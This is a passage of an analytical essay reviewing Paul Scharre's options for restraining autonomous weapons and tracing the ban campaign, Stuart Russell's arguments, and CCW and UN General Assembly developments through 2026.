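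Scharre's third option is a code of conduct with no legal force. Robots would not fire unless fired upon, and any return fire would have to be limited, discriminating and proportionate. He thinks rules this simple would be largely self-enforcing, because people are less likely to shoot at a robot if they expect it to shoot back. He expects the code to collapse in war, as the submarine rules did, but he accepts this because its purpose is to keep a crisis from escalating by accident.

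The code would not cover everything. Scharre admits that an attacker could shoot at a robot and then hide behind civilians, so that the robot's return fire killed the civilians. The rule about firing second would also not have settled what to do about the stolen drone, because nobody had fired.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a precedent, which CNAS (2021) lists among the measures the United States and the Soviet Union took to avoid miscalculation. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that the agreement does not fully cover uncrewed aircraft. A Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of one, which would have broken the agreement if that aircraft had carried a crew. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) discusses confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*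 suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement.

But War on the Rocks also reports scenario exercises in which such measures seemed as if they might not work in a full-blown crisis. This matters more than the objection that the rules would probably collapse in war, because Scharre designed them for crises. They might still be worth having for routine encounters.

### A principle of human judgement

Scharre's last option is meant to survive changes in technology. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he points out that international talks began in 2014, when deep learning was just taking off. A rule based on the technology of a given year could end up banning something useful or permitting something harmful. He would rather start by asking which decisions people should make even if machines could make them.

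In the book, Scharre derives an answer from the laws of war, which the Pentagon interprets as binding people, not weapons. A person, not a machine, therefore has to judge whether an attack is lawful. That person needs some specific information about the targets, the weapon, the surroundings and the context. The weapon also has to stay within limits of time, place, target and means of attack, because the judgement may no longer be valid if circumstances change.

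The HARM seems to pass this test easily, since the pilot knows which radar it is attacking. The Harpy is harder to judge because the person who launches it sets the area and the type of target but knows nothing about the particular radar, and two and a half hours is long enough for circumstances to change. Scharre leaves open how much information is enough and how wide the limits can be.

This is hard to reconcile with his demand for clarity. He rejected "meaningful human control" as too vague for a ban, but he now offers a principle that he describes as the idea behind that phrase and others like it. He defends it by arguing that the laws of war already contain open-ended terms. "Proportionality", for instance, is valuable even though it does not settle how many civilian deaths an attack can justify. A principle of human judgement could similarly be a benchmark for evaluating new weapons.

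That argument supports the principle as a benchmark, but not as a limit that enemies would keep to in war. Two enemies could apply the principle honestly and still accuse each other of breaking it, as they could with the 1923 draft rule on bombing towns near the front.

Scharre applies his conditions explicitly only to the two bans. Extending them to the other options gives roughly this comparison:

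| Proposal | Clear focal point | Horribleness against utility | Transparency | What Scharre expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on fully autonomous weapons | Possible for fixed and mobile systems, poor for missiles | Utility likely to win in war | Poor | Failure in war |
| Ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons | Good | Favors restraint | Poor, except for mass production | Restraint may be possible |
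| Rules of the road | Good if the rules are simple | Little to give up in peacetime | Better, since others can often see who fired | Useful in crises, collapse in war |
| Principle of human judgement | Poor | Depends how strictly states read it | Poor | A benchmark for new weapons |

### Ways to check on software

Transparency is a problem for most of these proposals because a missile can look the same whatever its software does. Scharre and Lamberth discuss four ways to address this problem in their 2022 paper.

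States could let inspectors examine each other's weapons and software. But the inspectors might learn how to defeat the weapons, and a government could install different software as soon as the inspectors left, which would be much faster than building more missiles. Scharre and Lamberth mention that continuous monitoring or building the limits into the hardware could help, but for now they consider inspections a weak solution.

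Another way is to limit features that others can see and that are hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. States worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because it would have been harder to verify which ones carried nuclear warheads. A limit on endurance could ban the Harpy and allow the HARM without requiring anyone to inspect their software. But it would also ban the Harop, even when an operator chooses its targets, and perhaps long-range missiles like the LRASM. States would have to give up weapons that nobody objects to. Such a limit also conflicts with Scharre's preference for rules about a new weapon's purpose.

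States could instead regulate behavior, such as how close a robotic ship may come to other ships or how it signals that it is about to use force. Scharre and Lamberth compare this to the "no cities" restrictions on bombing. That is not an encouraging model, since those restrictions failed in 1940, although it suits peacetime rules better than wartime ones. They acknowledge that a software update could quickly change a machine's behavior, and that some uses of AI, such as in nuclear command and control, cannot be observed from outside.

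The last approach is to control computer chips. Some parts of the chip industry depend on only a few companies and countries. In 2020 the United States used this to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan, by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment. But export controls can push a country to build its own industry, and more efficient computing may reduce the need for large numbers of advanced chips. Such controls would also do little about simple autonomous weapons, since the TASM could already search for ships on its own in 1982.

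## The case for a ban and what has happened since 2018

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 2013, looks at much of the same history as Scharre and is more hopeful about a treaty. In 2016 one of its members, Human Rights Watch, and a Harvard Law School clinic answered sixteen objections to a ban. They argued that a machine would struggle to tell a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier, because people judge this partly from tone of voice or gesture. The law also requires an attacker to weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military advantage, which the person launching the weapon cannot do properly because circumstances may change before it attacks. If the weapon does something that would be a war crime, there may be nobody to punish, since the machine has no intentions and the commander did not order that particular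 attack.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons had suggested allowing them only in places with few civilians, such as deserts or the deep sea. Human Rights Watch replied that people once defended cluster munitions in the same way, by imagining a lone military target in an empty desert. Armies then used cluster munitions in populated parts of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The campaign therefore preferred a complete ban to one limited to populated areas.

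Scharre drew the same lesson from the bombing of cities, but for a slightly different reason. Human Rights Watch expects armies to use whatever they have stockpiled, while Scharre worries more that enemies will disagree about which uses are permitted.

Campaigners also believe that a treaty can stigmatize a weapon and so restrain even states that never sign. Land mines are the usual example. The United States stayed out of the 1997 treaty, but it stopped producing antipersonnel mines and for decades hardly used them. That stigma has since weakened. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they feared Russia, which suggests that stigma works best on states that don't expect to be invaded.

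### Stuart Russell's argument from self-interest

The AI researcher Stuart Russell supports a ban but thinks the campaign made a strategic mistake by concentrating on machines that hit civilians by accident. In his essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he worries more about weapons that work as intended. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and because nobody has to supervise each one, an attacker could launch them all at once. With the right software, they could kill every male aged 12 to 60 in a city.

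This is why a treaty could help even if terrorists ignored it. They might build a few such weapons in a workshop, but a million would take a factory, and a ban could keep arms manufacturers from making them. Scharre agrees that mass production would be hard to hide.

Russell adds that a war with such weapons could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold. Scharre thinks restraint in bombing failed similarly, through a series of small steps. Russell sees this as a reason to ban the weapons altogether, since there would be no clear stopping point later.

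Russell also took part in a small meeting in 2019 that considered a compromise in which states would ban only autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. This would rule out swarms of small antipersonnel weapons but allow robotic tanks, submarines and aircraft. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thinks the compromise would be better than nothing, but it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pushing against the size limit. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons succeeded partly because they were morally simple. The chemical weapons ban even forbids soldiers to use irritants that many countries let their police use.

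### Scharre's objections

In chapter 21, Scharre complains that supporters of a ban have no shared idea of what it would cover. One diplomat may be thinking of the Harpy and another of a machine far beyond present technology. Campaigners answer that negotiators usually settle definitions last. For example, governments committed in February 2007 to banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians, but did not decide which ones those were until the final conference in May 2008.

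The talks on autonomous weapons have been much slower. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the CCW's members were still divided in 2025, eleven years after they first discussed the subject. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states feared that it would exclude weapons that only injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly because they feared that looser wording would include guided missiles. Scharre had faced the same problem with HARM and Harpy. These disagreements are about which existing weapons a rule would cover, and postponing them is unlikely to make them disappear.

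Scharre also objects that NGOs and militarily weaker states lead the movement, while the countries most likely to build the weapons stay out. After Russell addressed the CCW in Geneva in 2015, he found himself popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and British. The campaign replies that the stigma created by a treaty would affect the great powers even if they stayed out, as with land mines. Its support has also broadened. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 CCW members, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, that were ready to negotiate a new instrument, though they did not specify whether it should be legally binding. Scharre's description of the movement is therefore less accurate than it was in 2018, but his point about the great powers still holds.

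Scharre thinks those powers need a strategic reason to give up a weapon, rather than a humanitarian one. Russell offered one by comparing small autonomous weapons to biological weapons, which President Nixon renounced in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would make the United States less secure. The countries that are strongest without a cheap weapon of mass destruction have the most to lose from it. Governments now use strategic arguments too. The General Assembly resolution described in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) mentions an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. These arguments have not persuaded Washington or Moscow, so the framing was probably not the main obstacle.

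Scharre's last objection is that no preemptive ban meant to protect civilians has succeeded. Human Rights Watch had argued in 2016 that past disarmament treaties showed a preemptive ban was achievable, and campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers. That ban was preemptive, but it was meant to spare soldiers from suffering, so it does not refute Scharre. If armies already have autonomous weapons, as Russell says, a ban would no longer be preemptive, and the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions would be better comparisons. Those treaties succeeded for humanitarian reasons, but only after the weapons had injured many civilians.

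### The CCW talks of 2026

The CCW gave a group of government experts three years, from 2024 to 2026, to draw up elements of an "instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group adopted its final report on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report contains a description of lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on cuts. The final version leaves out ethics, the design and development of weapons, and any requirement that they be predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. Human Rights Watch still thought the report was a good enough basis for negotiations, which 76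 states supported by then.

The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November. Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the level of support halfway through the week. But the convention has 128 members and any one of them can block a decision. Magnus Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, followed the changes to the text. This is the sequence in Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*:

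| Time | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every important term in brackets and weaker alternatives beside them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
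| Saturday, about 2 am | Negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, 3.30 am | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate" in any form. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Farge (2026) also names the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. The conference's Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called it disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

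The outcome bears out Scharre's pessimism about the great powers and fits his point in chapter 20 that a ban's chances depend partly on how many countries have to cooperate. About 100 countries agreed on a goal but could not adopt it because the forum requires consensus. They could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for land mines and cluster munitions, and Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want them to prepare for this. Such a treaty would probably be stricter, but Russia and the United States would be free to ignore it.

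### Prohibitions combined with regulation

Most proposals would no longer ban all autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues report growing support for two tiers of rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use without breaking the laws of war, and the second would put limits and requirements on the rest. States still disagree about which weapons belong in each tier.

By Scharre's standards, the first tier is a weak focal point, because using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal and a government will rarely admit to owning one. The second tier consists of use restrictions, a kind of rule that has mostly failed in war. It depends on "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a phrase that most states in the expert group endorsed in 2025. Austria and Pakistan consider such control an implicit requirement of existing law, while the United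 States considers it only useful guidance, so two armies could accept the phrase and follow different rules.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and regulating the rest. Stop Killer Robots has a similar policy, which is now much closer to the ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons that Scharre found most promising in 2018 than to the sweeping ban he criticised.

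### General Assembly votes and American policy

The General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus, and its votes on autonomous weapons have been heavily in favor. It adopted its first resolution on the subject in 2023. The second passed in December 2024 with 166 votes in favor, 3 against (Russia, Belarus and North Korea) and 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. These resolutions are not binding and ask for less than a treaty, so a vote in favor does not commit a country to a ban.

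The American position has hardened most visibly on a related resolution about military AI in general. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported a version of the resolution in 2024 but voted against it in 2025, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to global governance of military AI.

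The Pentagon's January 2023 revision of its directive on autonomy in weapons still did not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The directive requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's limits, which barred the use of its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The decision shows that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of fully autonomous weapons open. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats it as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. This goes further than the evidence, because a government can refuse to let a supplier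 write its rules without planning to build what the supplier forbids.

### Autonomous targeting in recent wars

Reports about autonomous weapons in combat often confuse them with other military technology. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) refers to a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, but most military drones have a pilot. Israel has used software in Gaza to suggest targets, but people then approve the attacks, so the software is not an autonomous weapon.

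The evidence for truly autonomous attacks is thin:

- In Libya in 2020, one side used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate. A UN report of 2021 described how retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged". Issues in Science and Technology carries Russell's reading of this as autonomous killing. The UN experts did write that the weapons could attack without a data link, but they did not establish that a Kargu had chosen a particular victim by itself.
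- In Ukraine in 2023, the drone company Saker claimed that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Scharre repeated the claim in *Foreign Affairs* the following year and noted that nobody had independently verified it.
- Both sides in Ukraine use drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot picks out a vehicle, and software steers the drone for the last stretch. This is well established, but a person chooses the target, as with the HARM.

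ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones have struck targets independently in a few instances, but that there has been no widespread rollout. Their statement about the rollout is credible because activists have every reason to stress how far the technology has spread.

Scharre predicted that states at war would "flip the switch, and quickly" once jamming made human control inconvenient. Ukraine and Russia have fought amid constant jamming since 2022, and neither has promised to keep a person in control, but a general switch to full autonomy has not followed. Automated guidance on a drone's final approach has solved part of the jamming problem, and some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable that nobody can jam. This fits Scharre's suggestion in chapter 19 that armies may not need full autonomy better than it fits his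 forecast in chapter 21. It is weak evidence about whether a treaty would hold, since no treaty restrained either army. The switch may also be gradual. If software can follow a tank that a pilot has chosen, engineers can let the pilot choose from farther away, and then let the drone look for a tank in the general area.

Scharre's view that antipersonnel autonomous weapons have little military value now looks weaker. He was thinking mainly of sentry guns and massed infantry. In Ukraine, armies use small drones to hunt individual soldiers every day, and Ukrainian officials attribute most casualties at the front to drones. Pilots fly nearly all of these drones, so the casualties are evidence of the value of drones but not of autonomy. But jamming affects these drones too, which gives an army a reason to let software find the soldiers, and a shortage of trained pilots would give it another. Armies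 would lose more by giving up such weapons than Scharre assumed, which makes the clearest of his proposed bans harder to achieve.

### Scharre's position since 2023

In *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, Scharre proposed narrower measures, including a rule against autonomous weapons that target people. In the book he had presented this rule as one of four options and said only that restraint might be possible, so he is more willing to recommend it now. He has not revised his estimate of the rule's military disadvantage to reflect the fighting in Ukraine.

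Scharre also put more weight on competition. Army of None had stressed governments' fear of what others might build. In 2024 he warned that the speed of combat could push people out of decisions even if no government intended this.

One of his priorities was human control over nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use them. The rule is short, only two countries had to accept it, and neither gave up anything it wanted. But outsiders cannot check whether the two countries comply, and Russia did not join them.

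Voluntary rules on other military uses of AI have fared worse. In 2023 the United States was promoting a declaration on responsible use, which dozens of countries endorsed, but not China or Russia. At an international summit on military AI in 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of shared principles. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine among the signatories. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* argues that the United States and China are both abandoning earlier efforts to limit AI in war. Scharre faulted the campaign for lacking the support of great powers, but those powers have also lost interest in the more modest rules that he thought they might accept.
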